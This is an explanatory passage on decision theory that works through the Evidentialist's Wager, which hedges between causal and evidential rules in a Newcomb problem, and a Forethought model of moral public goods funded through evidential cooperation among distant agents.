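*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that these issues should concern even someone who thinks causal decision theory is probably right, provided that she is altruistic and not completely certain. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the prizes are doses of a cure for a fatal disease. Box A holds one dose. Box B holds ten if a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, expected you to take only that box, and otherwise holds nothing.

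On the evidential rule, taking only box B saves 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives on average, and taking both saves 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1. This rule therefore favours taking only box B by 8.8 lives. The causal rule favours taking both by one life, because box A always adds one dose.

Suppose you are 99% confident in the causal rule and 1% confident in the evidential one. If you weight the stakes under each rule by your confidence in it, you get 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 in favour of taking both boxes and 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 in favour of taking one, so you should take both.

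Now suppose that 1,025 other agents, scattered across space and time, face similar choices, and that your taking one box makes each of them one percentage point more likely to do the same. This adds the equivalent of 10.25 further choices like yours, so the stakes on the evidential rule rise by a factor of 11.25, to 99 lives. The stakes on the causal rule stay at one life, because you have no effect on the other agents. Weighted by your confidence in each rule, the stakes are now equal, at 0.99 lives each. With any more agents, you should take one box, even though you are 99% confident in the rule that favors taking both.

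The argument requires you to hedge between theories of rational choice as people hedge between weather forecasts. MacAskill and colleagues support this with cases in which the stakes are lopsided. Suppose the opaque box may hold a million doses and the transparent one holds only a stick of gum. Even someone fairly confident in causal decision theory might leave the gum, since she loses almost nothing if the theory is right. In a reversed version, where the transparent box holds a million doses and the gum is part of the prize for taking one box, most people would take both boxes. These two reactions are hard to explain unless the stakes matter.

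One could also object that the stakes under the two theories can't be compared because the theories have no common scale. The reply is that they disagree only about which probabilities to use, so a life saved is worth the same under both. This seems right, and it makes the comparison easier than one between rival moral theories. A harder problem is that you may also be unsure how to deal with uncertainty about decision theory, then unsure how to deal with that uncertainty, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues offer no solution to this regress, and they leave open whether hedging is rational.

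The wager also depends on beliefs about agents nobody has observed. If most of the linked agents do the opposite of what you do, taking one box is bad news, and even the evidential rule favors taking both. MacAskill and colleagues say the stakes will be high either way, because it would be a striking coincidence if the agents who choose as you do and those who choose the opposite were exactly equal in number. But if you think each group is equally likely to be larger by the same amount, the good and bad news cancel out on average. The stakes on the evidential rule then fall back to 8.8 lives, and you should take both boxes.

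A very small change would be enough to decide the choice again. Suppose one group outnumbers the other by a million agents, with links of one percentage point. You should then take one box if you are more than about 50.05% confident that the larger group matches you. You have some reason to believe this, since most people you know who think like you also tend to act like you. Even so, a decision about eleven doses of medicine would depend on a guess about agents in distant parts of the universe.

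In an infinite universe, the evidential stakes can grow without limit, so any confidence in the evidential rule above zero would be enough for it to determine the choice. Some people will see this as the strongest form of the wager, while others will take it as a sign that something is wrong with hedging, since a theory you consider almost certainly false could then determine nearly all your moral decisions.

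### Moral public goods

Evidential cooperation is most promising when all the linked agents value something in common, because no agent then has to work out a separate compromise with each of the others. In February 2026, the research organisation Forethought published *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future*, which applies this idea to things many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. As with other public goods, everyone would like the result but would rather others paid for it.

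The paper describes a hypothetical society after an explosion in AI capabilities, in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. They can use their resources to make simulations of themselves or to create something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values her own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good, and doesn't care about anyone else's simulations. If she decides alone, she spends everything on her own simulations and gets 1 unit of value. If all million people fund the shared good, each gets 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 units.

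This is a prisoner's dilemma with a million players. If everyone else funds the shared good, someone who keeps her galaxy gets 1 + 999,999 × 0.001 = 1,000.999 units, slightly more than she would get by funding it too. Governments usually solve such problems by taxing people, and Forethought thinks taxation is still the best method when the people can affect one another.

Voluntary agreements work less well, for a reason closely related to the problem of the decisive vote. If a contract takes effect only when everyone signs, each person is decisive and so has a reason to sign, but one stubborn or confused person can block it. If only 90% need to sign, the contract can survive a few refusals, but each person now has a reason to hold back and hope that enough others will sign. Forethought models a case with 1,000 people who value the shared good at 1% of their private one. In the equilibrium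 it examines, each person signs with about 89.5% probability, and the contract has only about a 33% chance of taking effect.

Evidential cooperation avoids this trade-off. If keeping your resources for yourself is evidence that others will keep theirs, you can't expect to enjoy a shared good that they fund. Cooperation therefore doesn't require anyone to be causally decisive or to enforce a contract. Distant agents can also take the place of fellow citizens. A dictator who owned every galaxy would have no one on Earth to cooperate with and would spend everything on simulations. But if she were an evidentialist, she could treat her own spending on the shared good as evidence that agents elsewhere in the universe were funding it too.

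In Forethought's model, whether this is worthwhile depends on a ratio:

(linked agents who share your values about the common good) ÷ (linked agents who share your private values)

When you fund the common good, you benefit from the spending of every linked agent who values it, but when you fund your private good, you benefit only from the spending of those who share your private values. Suppose five billion linked agents value the common good and a million of them also share your private values. The first group is 5,000 times as large as the second, so you should fund the common good even if you value your private good a thousand times as much.

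This calculation treats all the links as equally strong, which Forethought does for simplicity. If agents who share your private values are ten times as closely linked to you as the rest, they should count for ten times as much. The ratio then falls to about 500, and you should keep your resources for yourself. DiGiovanni's objection therefore bears directly on the model. Forethought's researchers disagree among themselves about how strongly private values correlate with ways of deciding, and so about how large the ratio is likely to be. Someone whose only private goal is her own consumption avoids most of this difficulty, because no other agent shares that goal.

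The model also assumes that each extra unit of a good is worth as much as the last. Forethought tried other assumptions and found that coordination usually increased spending on shared goods and never reduced it. But many people today seem to spend a fairly fixed share of their income on moral causes, whatever that money can achieve. If that is what they really want, learning that agents across the universe will match their gifts won't persuade them to give more. The agents may also agree to fund something that isn't worth funding. Forethought mentions that people might cooperate to punish wrongdoers excessively, which would be worse than each of them spending the money on herself.
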